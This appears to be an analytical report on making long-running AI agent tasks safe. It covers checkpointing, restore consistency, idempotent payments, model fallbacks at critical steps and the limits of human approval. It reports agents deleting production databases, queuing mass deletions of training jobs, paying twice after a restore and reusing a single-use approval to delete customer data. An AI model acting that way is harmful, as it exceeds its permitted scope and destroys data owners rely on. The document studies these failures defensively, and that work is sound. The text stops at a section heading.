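Halamish and Tokarev, of the security company Cyera, assembled one of the largest collections of incidents. They started with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and picked out the relevant ones using Claude Opus 4.7, followed by manual review. This left 344 verified incidents, of which 188 involved no outside attacker. They classify 65 as deletions of data or code.

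Deletions account for 65 of the 344 incidents in the list. Estimating the chance that an agent will delete something would also require the number of tasks that agents carried out with the ability to delete data, including the uneventful ones. Nobody has published that number. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They note that companies were widely adopting programming agents at the same time, so the risk per task could have fallen while the count rose.

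The count is also unreliable. Halamish and Tokarev believe they see only a fraction of cases, because companies can quietly repair the damage or may never notice it. Cyera sells protection against such incidents, so it has a reason to emphasise them. Halamish and Tokarev's three main categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither the 344 nor the 188.

Dramatic stories are easy to find but hard to correct. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists significant data loss, although the host recovered everything. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports an AI deletion that probably never happened.

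Near misses rarely become public. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. An automated check caught the commands before they ran, and the case is public only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

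## How should checkpoints be placed and restored?

PocketOS got its data back because Railway had a copy that the agent couldn't reach. But an agent needs more than the data to continue a job. A checkpoint is a saved state that the harness can use to resume a task or roll it back. Suppose an agent has to pay 40 supplier invoices and its server crashes partway through. A usable checkpoint would hold all of the following.

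| Contents | In this job | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | The payment list, scripts, installed packages and running programs | The agent works from old files, or its commands fail |
| Trajectory or handover notes | Which invoices the agent has checked, and why it skipped two | It pays an invoice that the company disputes |
| Actions already sent to outside systems | 17 payments, with the bank's reference for each | It pays the same suppliers again |
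| Approvals | A manager has approved invoices 1 to 20 and hasn't answered about the rest | It reuses the approval, or pays without one |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | One pinned model, its instructions and the payment tool | A different model continues under different instructions, and nobody notices |

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save and restore agents. Some save only the conversation and workflow progress, some save project files, and others save an entire virtual machine with its running programs. The paper found no general mechanism in any of them for keeping checkpoints consistent with payments, messages and other outside actions.

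The meaning of saved text can also change over time. In 1,735 agent runs, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 phrases in the saved state whose meaning depends on outside circumstances, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". A note to pay "everything due now" covers more invoices on Monday than it did on Friday, so a checkpoint should contain the date and the invoice numbers.

A checkpoint should record the model's version, because restoring it on a different model also hands the task over to that model. The new model may be unable to read the saved reasoning, just as Opus can't read Fable 5.1's. Software can at least detect the mismatch. UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing* explains that Inspect, the institute's testing software, stops with an error if someone changes which folders a run saves and then resumes it. A harness could apply the same rule to changes in the model, prompt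 and tools.

### Restoring only the files or only the conversation

Suppose an agent repairs a security flaw in a program, tests the repair and notes that the tests passed. A later step fails, and the user restores the files from before the repair but keeps the conversation. The agent may then release the faulty program because the conversation still includes the passing test result, which applies only to the repaired version. If the user instead restores only the conversation, the agent may repeat a change that is still in the files. For example, an agent that has already raised every price in a file by 5% would have no record of doing so and might raise them again.

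In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They let GPT-5.4 return to an earlier point whenever it got stuck on one of 82 long engineering tasks, then disabled parts of the mechanism.

| What happened when the agent was stuck | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| It carried on without rewinding | 62.2% |
| It got back the files and the conversation, plus a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
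| The same, but the files stayed as they were | 43.9% |
| The same, but the conversation stayed as it was | 65.9% |
| The same, but without the note | 51.2% |

Rewinding the conversation without the files was much worse than not rewinding. Leaving out the note was also harmful, probably because the agent repeated the approach that had just failed. The tasks include many operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which favours rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the full method raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

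Restoring an agent's files and conversation may not be enough to recover from a crash. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) crashed agents once during each of a set of command-line tasks. Restoring only the conversation led to correct recovery in 8% to 13% of tasks, and restoring the files as well raised this to between 28% and 42%. Many of the other tasks depended on programs that had been running when the agent crashed, such as a server it had started. When the researchers' system also restored those programs, every task recovered.

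The checkpoints built into commercial products cover less than users might assume. Claude Code lets the user restore the code, the conversation or both, but Anthropic warns that it tracks only changes made with its file-editing tools. If the agent deletes a file with a shell command, rewinding doesn't bring it back. Restoring both can therefore remove the record of the deletion from the conversation while the file stays deleted. This gap is large because shell commands made up 60% of the tool calls recorded in *Crab*.

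Rewinding also usually leaves in place a helper agent's edits and most changes made by the user or another session. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, which is for developers who build their own agents, describes the same restriction to changes made with file-editing tools. Claude Code creates a checkpoint before each user prompt, so an agent that works for six hours after a single prompt has only a checkpoint from before it began. Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history.

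Inspect saves checkpoints between the agent's turns, by default after every 500,000 tokens. Each checkpoint includes the conversation and the agent's home folder, but not running programs or the agent's effects on outside systems. If a save fails, Inspect by default logs a warning and continues, so an operator who never reads the log may discover after a crash that the last good checkpoint is hours old.

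### A crash just after a payment

No checkpoint of the agent's own computer can cover the bank. In the invoice job, the trouble could happen like this:

1. The harness saves a checkpoint in which invoice 18 is approved and unpaid.
2. The agent sends the payment, and the bank makes it.
3. The server crashes before the harness records the bank's reply.
4. The harness restarts from the checkpoint. Invoice 18 is still approved and unpaid, so the agent pays it again.

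In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues deliberately caused this in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. One step in their workflow made a payment and then fetched a receipt from a service that an attacker controlled. The service returned an error, so the step never finished, and LangGraph repeated the whole step, including the payment, under the original approval.

Recording the payment first doesn't help, because a crash before the payment then leaves an unpaid supplier marked as paid. The team tested both orders on 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to computing resources, and forced a failure between the action and the record each time. Acting first led to a repeated or missing action in 90 cases, and recording first in 93.

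A better method uses an action log that the harness never rolls back. Before sending the payment, the harness records the invoice, the amount and a request identifier. Once the bank replies, the harness adds the result. After a crash, the harness must check with the bank about any payment whose entry has no result.

If the bank supports it, the identifier can also serve as an idempotency key, which makes a repeated request harmless. When a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the result of the first and moves no more money.

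This works only if the key stays the same, so the model should not generate it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a simulated bank that rejected duplicate identifiers. In all ten trials with a restore, the agent made up a new identifier and paid twice. It never paid twice in ten trials without a restore. This was a small test with one model, Qwen3-32B, but the cause is simple and so is the fix. The harness can build the key from the invoice number and log it before the agent sends anything.

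Restoring a checkpoint can also let an agent reuse a single-use approval. Zheng and colleagues had an agent use one to delete a customer's data, then restored the agent to the moment before the deletion. The restored agent tried to use the same approval to delete another customer's data. It succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, and failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

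An approval can also take effect several times without a rollback. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) had several processes resume the same LangGraph task while it was waiting for an answer. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process carried out the approved action. In another test, Khan answered the same saved request first with yes and then with no, and LangGraph returned the result for yes both times. If a manager approves a payment and then rejects it after a rollback, the payment could therefore still go out.

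### Sagas

When a job fails halfway, someone may have to reverse the steps that succeeded. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long database transaction into a sequence of small ones so that it doesn't hold up shorter transactions. If the sequence can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the steps already completed.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the car booking fails, a saga compensates by cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The hotel may charge a fee, so compensation doesn't always restore the original state. If the agent has already sent the email, it can only send a correction.

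The Atomix system holds back irreversible actions until the rest of the job is settled. In a test with 500 emails that should not have gone out, a saga let 400 through, restoring a checkpoint and retrying let 200 through, and Atomix let none through. All the methods delivered 500 valid emails. For general recovery, Atomix had almost no advantage over checkpoints. With faults in 30% of tool calls, it cleanly finished 17 of 30 customer service tasks, compared with 16 for restoring a checkpoint and retrying.

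The holding method depends on someone labelling the tools correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues misclassified the email tool, 300 of the 500 bad emails went out. The method also can't help when the next step depends on the result of the held action, such as when an agent needs a customer's reply before it can continue. And if a job ends with two irreversible actions, the second may fail after the first has taken effect.

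Someone also has to choose the compensating steps. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to teams of agents and saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, so that the system can reverse the step much later, even if the original agent is no longer available. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that *SagaLLM* relies on a language model to find the compensating operation and its inputs, and that the model may hallucinate either. For example, a hallucinated booking reference could cancel another customer's hotel room. It seems safer for a developer to write the compensating step when adding the tool, and for the harness to fill in the reference from the action log.

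### Replaying what the model already decided

If a harness reruns a whole job after a crash, the model might make different decisions. Durable execution avoids this by recording the result of every outside call, including calls to the model. AI Engineer describes how Temporal, a widely used system, does this. The developer keeps calls to models and tools separate from the workflow code, which must always take the same path when given the same results. After a crash, Temporal reruns the workflow code, using the recorded results instead of repeating the calls, until it reaches the call that had not finished and makes it again.

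Suppose the model decided at step 9 to skip an invoice because it was disputed, and the job crashed at step 25. During the replay, the harness reuses the recorded decision. If it asked the model again, the model might decide to pay it, and the recorded results of steps 10 to 24 would no longer match the job.

Models vary their answers partly because they choose words with some randomness. Zheng and colleagues point out that even with the randomness turned off, small rounding differences on the chips can change the output. In the *Safe to Resume?* experiments, Wu and colleagues restored a checkpoint and reran the later steps with the same model, DeepSeek-v4, under the same conditions. In 67.7% of runs, the outcome differed in a way that could affect the task. A different answer is even more likely if the model has changed since the crash.

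If the harness replays recorded answers after a change of model, the incoming model makes only the decisions that the outgoing model had not reached. The harness still needs an action log and fixed keys to prevent the double payment, because it records a call's result only after the call returns.

Operators should also test whether their framework works as documented. Khan tested five frameworks in July 2026 with simple programs in place of a model, so a model's mistakes could not explain the results.

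| Framework | Documentation | Result after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed steps don't run again | A completed and recorded task ran again |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Restoring doesn't rerun completed work | Completed actions ran again |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Earlier work may run again, so users must make it safe to repeat | Earlier work ran again |

Another framework, pydantic-graph, could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step. Newer versions may behave differently, but the test is easy to repeat. The operator has the agent perform a harmless action, such as adding a line to a file, and kills the process immediately after the harness has recorded the action. The operator then resumes the task and counts the lines.

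### Faster checkpoints

Saving an agent's entire environment used to be slow. In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) measured 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore with E2B, a commercial service that saves whole virtual machines. But an average step in their programming tasks changed only about 12% of the program memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox saves only these changes, which takes about 11 milliseconds while the agent is already waiting for the model. *SPROUT* (2026) uses a similar approach to save an agent's disk and context after every turn.

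Crab reduces checkpointing overhead by skipping unnecessary checkpoints. More than 75% of turns changed nothing that a recovery would need, for example because the agent had only read a file. Skipping these checkpoints matters most when many agents share a computer. With 96 agents on one machine, saving everything at every turn made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to some outside services. When an agent changes a remote database, Planarian saves the old values in the same database transaction as the change, so a crash can't leave one saved without the other. To undo the change, it restores the local files and programs and writes the old values back.

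| System | What it restores | Measured cost | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | Workspace files and conversation | No limit on time or tokens | 30% of stuck runs recovered, against 8% without it |
| Crab | Files and running programs | Within 1.9% of the time without a crash | All tasks recovered after one crash each |
| DeltaBox | Files and running programs | 11 ms to save, 2 ms to restore | Saving and restoring took 1–2% of total time, down from 39–51% |
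| Planarian | Files, running programs and supported remote services | 1–3% more time | The agent's changes to a remote database could be undone |

Each team measured its own system on different tasks, so the table doesn't show which is best. Proving that a restored environment is the same as the original is also hard. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) compares what an agent observes before and after a restore, but notes that such checks don't prove the two states are equivalent, especially when the environment involves outside services.

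### How often to save

If an agent saves too often, it spends its time saving. If it saves too rarely, a crash destroys a lot of work. Let *C* be the time one checkpoint takes, *M* the average time between failures and *T* the working time between checkpoints. Saving costs a fraction *C*/*T* of the working time. A failure destroys half an interval on average, so repeated work costs about *T*/(2*M*). The sum is smallest at Young's interval:

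$$T = \sqrt{2CM}.$$

If a checkpoint takes 2 minutes and a failure occurs every 240 minutes, the formula gives an interval of the square root of 960, or about 31 minutes. Saving and repeated work then take about 13% of the working time, compared with 22% when saving every 10 minutes and 27% when saving every two hours. The formula is an approximation that works when checkpoints and recovery are much shorter than the time between failures.

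If each save takes 11 milliseconds, as with DeltaBox, and the failure rate stays the same, the interval between saves falls to about 18 seconds. A typical turn in *Crab*'s command-line tasks took just over 3 seconds, so the agent would save about every five turns. When saving is this fast, it may be simpler to save after every turn that changes something.

*Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) points out that the formula assumes every checkpoint takes the same time to save and that recovery returns to the last consistent checkpoint. An agent that has just downloaded a large dataset needs more time to save than one that has edited a line of text. The formula also counts only lost time, so a minute in which the agent pays a supplier has the same weight as a minute in which it reads a file. The harness should therefore log every payment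 immediately, whatever the checkpoint interval.

### Errors already in the checkpoint

Young's formula also assumes that someone notices a failure at once, but a wrong account number in a supplier list can go unnoticed. Suppose the agent saves every 31 minutes, the wrong number enters the list at minute 20, and somebody notices it at minute 100. The checkpoints from minutes 31, 62 and 93 all contain the error. If the harness keeps only the latest three, it has no clean copy left.

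*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that a delay in noticing errors barely changes the best interval between checkpoints if the system can keep all of them. The system still has to return to an older checkpoint and repeat more work. When storage is limited, the harness has to keep checkpoints for longer than errors usually stay hidden. If people find errors within a day, a harness that saves every 31 minutes needs to keep at least 47 checkpoints. Hermes, an agent that Wu and colleagues tested, keeps at most 20 per project by default and leaves files larger than 10 megabytes out of them.

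Checking the work before saving it limits how far an error can spread. For the supplier list, a program could compare every account number with the last approved version and reject any change that nobody requested. If the check finds every error, the latest checkpoint is always clean, but an error now means redoing the whole interval's work because the check only finds it at the end. The best interval becomes the square root of (*C* + *V*) × *M*, where *V* is the checking time. With a three-minute check and the earlier figures, the best interval is about 35 minutes.

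Real checks miss some errors, so a harness still needs to keep older checkpoints. Inspect accepts a checkpoint only after writing a final record file. This protects against a half-finished save but can't detect a supplier list that was saved in full but is wrong.

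## How can a task be arranged so that no model change falls at a critical step?

A critical step is one that contains an irreversible action or makes one unavoidable. Older checkpoints help when an error is found late, but no checkpoint can restore a database that an agent has deleted along with every copy. Operators can't rule out a model change during a long job, but they can make one unlikely during the few steps where it could do lasting damage.

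### A 200-step migration

Suppose an online shop has an agent move its customer accounts and orders to a new database, which takes 200 steps. In the first 190, the agent studies the old database, writes a program to convert the records, copies them and tests the copy. Then it switches the shop over:

- **Step 191:** stop the website from changing the old database.
- **Step 192:** copy whatever customers have changed since the first copy.
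- **Step 193:** compare the two databases.
- **Step 194:** connect the website to the new database and reopen it.
- **Step 195:** place a test order and check that it arrives.
- **Step 196:** delete the old database.

The last four steps are cleanup and a report. Only the deletion is strictly irreversible, but the five steps before it determine whether it destroys anything the shop still needs.

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of a model change, the chance of no change is 82% over the whole 200-step job (0.999^200) and 99.4% over the six-step window. The 0.1% is an assumption. Anthropic's launch figure of fallbacks in under 5% of sessions can't be converted into a rate per step, because sessions vary so much in length.

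| Assumed chance per step | No change in 200 steps | No change in the six steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 13% | 94% |

At any of these rates, the gain comes from shortening the exposed window, not from making changes rarer. Real changes also depend on the work being done. Commands that handle passwords and shut down services might trigger a safety classifier more often than copying addresses does.

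The 99.4% figure accounts only for a change inside the window. At the same rate, there is a 17% chance that the model changes during the first 190 steps, and the replacement may still be running when the switchover begins. A person or program therefore has to check whether the model has changed.

### Fewer decisions in the window

Before step 191, the agent should finish everything that needs thought, including rehearsing the switchover on a copy and deciding which differences between the databases would be a reason to stop.

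It can also put the six commands in a script. The model then only has to decide to start the script, and ordinary software carries out the rest, which reduces the chance of a model change at that point to 0.1%. The script has to stop at any unexpected result, such as a different number of orders in the two databases, and a model or a person then has to decide what to do. A script also repeats its author's mistakes, and a rehearsal on 1,000 accounts may not reveal problems that occur with two million.

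Leaving the deletion out of the window and keeping the old database for a week may be better still. This costs little more than storage. But the old copy goes out of date as soon as the website reopens, so returning to it would lose the new orders. Some owners also can't wait, for instance because a contract requires the deletion by a fixed date.

### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Using a pinned version protects the job if the provider points an old name at a new model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights and configuration behind a model ID never change. An alias can look like a pinned version, though. `claude-sonnet-4-6` is pinned, while `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the latest dated release of that model.

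The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the software that picks each word from the model's output, so pinning a model ID doesn't prevent a safety fallback. If a model with a stable ID starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers a change in this surrounding software the most likely cause.

Software updates can also undo a pin. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, one version of Claude Code replaces `claude-fable-5` in a user's personal settings with the alias `fable`, which now normally means Fable 5.1. It shows a notice of this change once. It doesn't change the same entry in a project's settings, so a pin is safer there. Aliases also differ between services. For example, `opus` means Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own API and Opus 4.6 on Microsoft Foundry.

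Splitting the migration over two days also risks resuming it on a different model. Claude Code normally resumes a session on the model it was using, but on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry it uses the current settings instead, which may have changed overnight.

An operator can check in a minute whether a model will be retired before a task ends. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on Friday 11 December 2026, so a migration that starts using it that Monday has to finish by Friday. The model list in OpenAI's API can include each model's shutdown date, so the harness can block any job that would run past it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, after which requests to it fail with an error. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they run, so the operator has to check the right list. Checking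 these dates doesn't protect against an emergency withdrawal like that of Fable 5 in June.

### Checking which model answered

A model menu or settings file shows the model the user asked for, which may not be the one that answers. In *Cursor is changing models without warning and sometimes mid task*, letters-s_s complained of this, and Cursor's staff replied that it was a known class of bugs. They had fixed several in March, but the software still silently overrode the user's choice in some cases. When Cursor's automatic router chooses the model, Cursor hides the model's name by default.

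The response is better evidence of which model wrote a command. Anthropic's API names the model in every response, but a harness that receives replies piece by piece can get the name wrong. If a classifier stops Fable 5 partway through a reply and Opus takes over, the opening event has already named Fable 5. A harness that reads only that event would approve a command from Opus as if Fable 5 had written it. Anthropic tells developers to take the name from the marker where the models change and from the usage record at the end.

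Even a correct name doesn't rule out a hidden safeguard or a badly configured server.

### Keeping the delete permission out of reach

The agent doesn't need permission to delete anything during the first 190 steps. The harness can withhold the credentials for the switchover until the expected model has answered, and check again before each of the six commands, because a different model could write the command at step 196 even if the check at step 190 passed. If the operator has its own harness, the simplest rule is to compare the model name on each response with the pinned version before running any command from it.

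In Claude Code, an operator can build something similar with hooks, which are small programs that run at fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, one kind runs before a tool call and can block it. Another runs before a model change requested by the user or a connected program, and can block that too. A third runs after any model change, including one that Claude Code made by itself, but can only report it. The operator could have the third hook record the current model and the first block destructive commands unless the recorded model is the intended one.

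The reporting hook runs in the background, so this arrangement might let a command through before the record is up to date. The operator should force a model change during the rehearsal to check whether the block works.

Blocking commands by their wording is also unreliable, as the July database loss showed, so it is safer to give the agent a database account without permission to delete. More powerful credentials must be stored where the agent cannot read them, unlike the token at PocketOS.

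### Pausing instead of switching

A Claude Code user who has turned off automatic switching can respond to a flagged request by accepting the other model or by editing the prompt and retrying. In non-interactive mode there is no user to ask, so the turn ends with a refusal. When a helper agent's request is flagged, the helper fails, and the main agent receives the error and decides what to do about the unfinished work.

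An administrator can get the same result with a list of permitted models, because Claude Code doesn't fall back to a model that isn't on the list. By default, though, the entry `claude-opus-5` also permits Opus 5.5, so the administrator has to turn on exact matching.

A pause can also do harm. At step 100 it delays the job, but at step 192 the shop is closed and neither database is in service. If nobody looks until morning, the shop loses a night's sales, which may be worse than letting another model finish. The solution is to plan a way out of each step in advance and have an ordinary program carry it out, since there may be no model available.

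| Where the job stops | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Steps 191 to 193 | Reopens the website on the old database |
| Step 194 | Finds out which database the website is using and reopens it there |
| Step 195 | Keeps the website on the new database if basic checks pass, and keeps the old one |
| Step 196 | Finds out whether the deletion has happened, and doesn't repeat it |

With these exits, a pause is tolerable almost anywhere. Recovery is difficult if a new database turns out to be faulty after customers have placed orders in it, because somebody then has to merge the old and new records by hand, whichever model was used.

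Rehearsing a task with the same files may show whether a fallback is likely before the real run, when a fallback would be harmless. Claude Code's first request includes the project's instructions and recent file changes, and Anthropic warns that security or biology material in either can trigger a fallback before the user has typed anything unusual.

### Keeping the model, or keeping the service running

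A task that allows no substitute model cannot continue when its model is unavailable. Companies that run agents therefore need a plan for outages, and their published designs differ in how strictly they keep to the chosen model.

| System | What it does when the model fails | When it won't change model |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra | Sends the request to another provider of the same model, then tries other approved models | The task needs one model's features, or a user is already receiving the reply |
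| Claude Code | Tries up to three backup models, if the user has listed any | Rate limits, billing problems and connection errors |
| Hermes | Tries other accounts with the same provider, then a backup model | A scheduled job is pinned to its own model; optionally, a rate limit will end soon |

Sierra, which sells customer service agents, separates the model from the company that runs it. Sierra's *Preserving agent behavior while serving LLMs reliably* gives the example of a GPT model available from both OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure. If one of them is overloaded, Sierra sends it less traffic and then slowly adds more, so that the load doesn't bounce back and forth. It drops low-priority requests first. The system considers another model only when the current one is short of capacity everywhere, and it chooses only from a list that developers have validated for that task.

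This approach suits the migration well, although Sierra gives no figures on how often it avoids a model change. The same model can also perform differently on another company's servers, as the gpt-oss tests showed, so the operator should rehearse with the second provider too.

Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, prioritizes uninterrupted service. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* calls the change of model "seamless" because the conversation and tool calls carry over. They do, but experiments on handoffs show that the quality of the work can still change. Switching also costs money because the new model has to read the whole history at full price, when a cache would have saved 75% to 90%. The original model may have to do the same when it returns.

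An outage can also damage the conversation record. If no model is available to write a summary when Hermes needs to shorten the conversation, Hermes drops the middle without one. That could remove an instruction from step 40 to keep the old database until the accountant has checked it.

Claude Code's backup list and Hermes both return to the original model when the user sends the next message, which in a chat is usually within minutes. But if the shop's owner starts all 200 steps with one message, a short overload at step 60 could result in the backup model performing the deletion. The owner can avoid this by asking for the first 190 steps in one message and the switchover in another. However, Nous Research notes that if the original model is still rate-limited, Hermes stays on the backup until the limit resets.

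For the first 190 steps, it is reasonable to let the model change to keep the task running, as long as the harness records each change. During the switchover, I expect most operators would do better to use another provider of the same model or stop.

### After an unplanned change

Suppose the check at step 190 shows that the model changed at step 150. The harness should first stop at a safe boundary by letting the current command finish and starting no new one. If a result is missing, the harness should check in the database or service whether the action took place.

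The operator then checks the workspace with programs rather than relying on the new model's reading of the history. In the migration, the operator would compare record counts and totals, rerun the conversion tests, and confirm that the website still uses the old database and that nobody has released the delete permission.

What comes next depends on what can still be undone:

- **Continue with the full record.** This is usually right when the new model is weaker than the old one, because in the programming experiments weaker models benefited from the stronger model's history. The shop could let it finish copying and bring the original model back for the switchover.
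- **Continue from the files and a short note.** This suits a stronger model taking over from a weaker one, whose record can mislead it. The note has to include every standing instruction, especially which database is live.
- **Restart from a checkpoint.** At step 150 only the new copy would be lost, so a restart is cheap if the tests fail. At step 195 it isn't possible, because customers are already using the new database.

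Bringing the original model back is a second handoff and needs the same checks. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and monitoring the first turns after a change. The shop should therefore never run step 191 immediately after a change. The new model can do a few harmless steps first, such as repeating the comparison and explaining any differences.

### Testing a replacement on past work

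Operators can also test a replacement model beforehand. Khraishi and colleagues propose a "handoff regression", which replays the openings of past conversations through a candidate model before an upgrade or a fallback. If the company that runs the shop's software has done 50 similar migrations, it can cut each record at step 190 and ask the candidate for the next action. A candidate that skips the comparison or proposes the deletion too early fails the test.

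Replaying one action is easy, but it doesn't show how the candidate would finish the task. Once the candidate acts differently from the original model, the recorded results no longer apply, so a longer test needs a working copy of both databases. A small number of replays can also miss rare failures. By the rule of three, 50 replays without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

The average score from such a test may hide the turns on which a new model does worse. LiteLLM's *Auto Router [Add-on]* reports a trial on live traffic in which the chosen models matched or beat the current one on 88.1% of 143 judged turns and did worse on the other 17. That may be acceptable for reading files if the new model is cheaper, but the operator would want to look at those 17 turns before letting a cheaper model handle a deletion.

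Khraishi and colleagues also suggest using the replays to find changes that improve the work, and their own experiments include plenty of those.

### What Cursor found about switching

In Cursor's April 2026 post, Heule and Katz recommend staying with one model for a conversation "unless you have a reason to switch". Besides tools and history that are unfamiliar to the new model, they mention a slower, more expensive first turn and details that a summary made at the switch can lose. They do not report that switching made the work worse, and the word "harmful" in the post refers to failed tool calls.

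In July, Cursor launched a router that chooses a model for every request. In *Model changes mid-conversation in the Auto Routers*, igor asked whether this contradicted the earlier practice of keeping one model. Cursor's staff replied that changes within a chat were intended, and that anyone wanting a single model throughout should select it by name.

The savings look real. Three large customers paid 30% to 50% less than they would have paid to send the same requests to Opus 4.8, and Cursor saw no decrease in quality. In a forum reply, Cursor said the savings remained significant after counting the lost caches. Khalil's *Subtask-Specific Routing* reports that an experimental router matched Opus 5 on part of SWE-bench Verified at 46% lower cost by choosing a model for each phase of the work. Both companies sell routers, but the results are plausible because agents spend much of their time reading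 files and running tests.

They are good evidence against a general rule that a model should never change during a conversation, but much weaker evidence about the six steps. Cursor judges quality by whether users seem satisfied and how much of the code they keep, averaged over millions of requests, so one deleted database would hardly change either figure.

A planned change of model can also be timed to do the least harm. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes Factory Router, which picks a model for each session and is claimed to save 20% to 25%. Claude Code has a setting that plans with Opus and carries out the plan with the cheaper Sonnet. That order is probably wrong for the migration, because the cheaper model would do the deletion. The shop could instead have a cheap model do the copying and switch to a stronger one after step 190, once the tests have passed. Heule and Katz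 suggest starting a helper agent with an empty context to avoid the problems of a switch. The stronger model could start that way, with the files, the test results and the owner's instructions, and check the cheap model's work before getting permission to delete anything.

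## When does human review prevent a harmful action?

A person can also control whether the agent may delete the shop's old database. How much this protects the database depends on when the agent must ask for permission and what information the request includes.

### Four ways to review a task

| Form of review | In the migration | Can it stop an irreversible action? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The owner allows or refuses every command | Yes, if the owner recognises the harmful one |
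| Approval of a plan | The owner reads all the steps before the agent starts | Yes, if the harm is visible in the plan, but not if the agent departs from it |
| Review at a checkpoint | The agent stops after step 190 and the owner checks the copy | Only actions that come after the stop |
| Inspection afterwards | The owner reads the log the next day | No, but it may reveal a loss while a copy still exists |

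According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents of the time asked for confirmation only at the end. This works for a draft report but is too late to prevent a deletion. In three user studies for *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who inspected an agent's work afterwards missed errors in long records of its actions, and summaries could hide the errors. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers didn't inspect an agent's code closely because they treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

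In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took fewer problematic actions, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it appeared.

### How many harmful actions do people catch?

People who supervise automated systems often trust the output too much, which researchers call automation bias. They can also lose attention after answering many similar requests, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. These rates are consistent with both problems, but they alone don't show how many harmful actions reviewers miss, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also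 approve 97% of prompts if 97% of them were harmless.

Anthropic commissioned a trial with 1,053 paid professional testers to measure how often people refuse dangerous commands. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the trial replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

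Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, and they might be more careful with their own projects.

People did much better in Alex Wauters's browser game, where players approve or deny an agent's commands. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, covers 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. About 34% of the commands were threats and players knew it was a test, which probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's trial.

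*AI Agent Permissions*, Kelly's post for a company that sells permission software, breaks down Wauters's results by type of threat. Players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of commands that went beyond the task, such as ones that read stored passwords. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time. That command runs a script stored in another file. The script was malicious, and the game had displayed it just above the prompt.

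Reviewers at work also seem to become less strict with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code on GitHub. They approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study didn't measure code quality directly.

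Reviewers who approve actions too readily may be acting out of habit rather than fatigue. WorkOS, a software company, summarises a 2025 field study of healthcare professionals that found no credible evidence that their judgements got worse as they made more of them. If habit is the cause, rest won't help much, but a prompt that looks different from the routine ones might.

Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule that allowed all shell commands, or one with practically the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counted automatic approval as a factor in 80. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect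 on the files.

### What a reviewer needs to see

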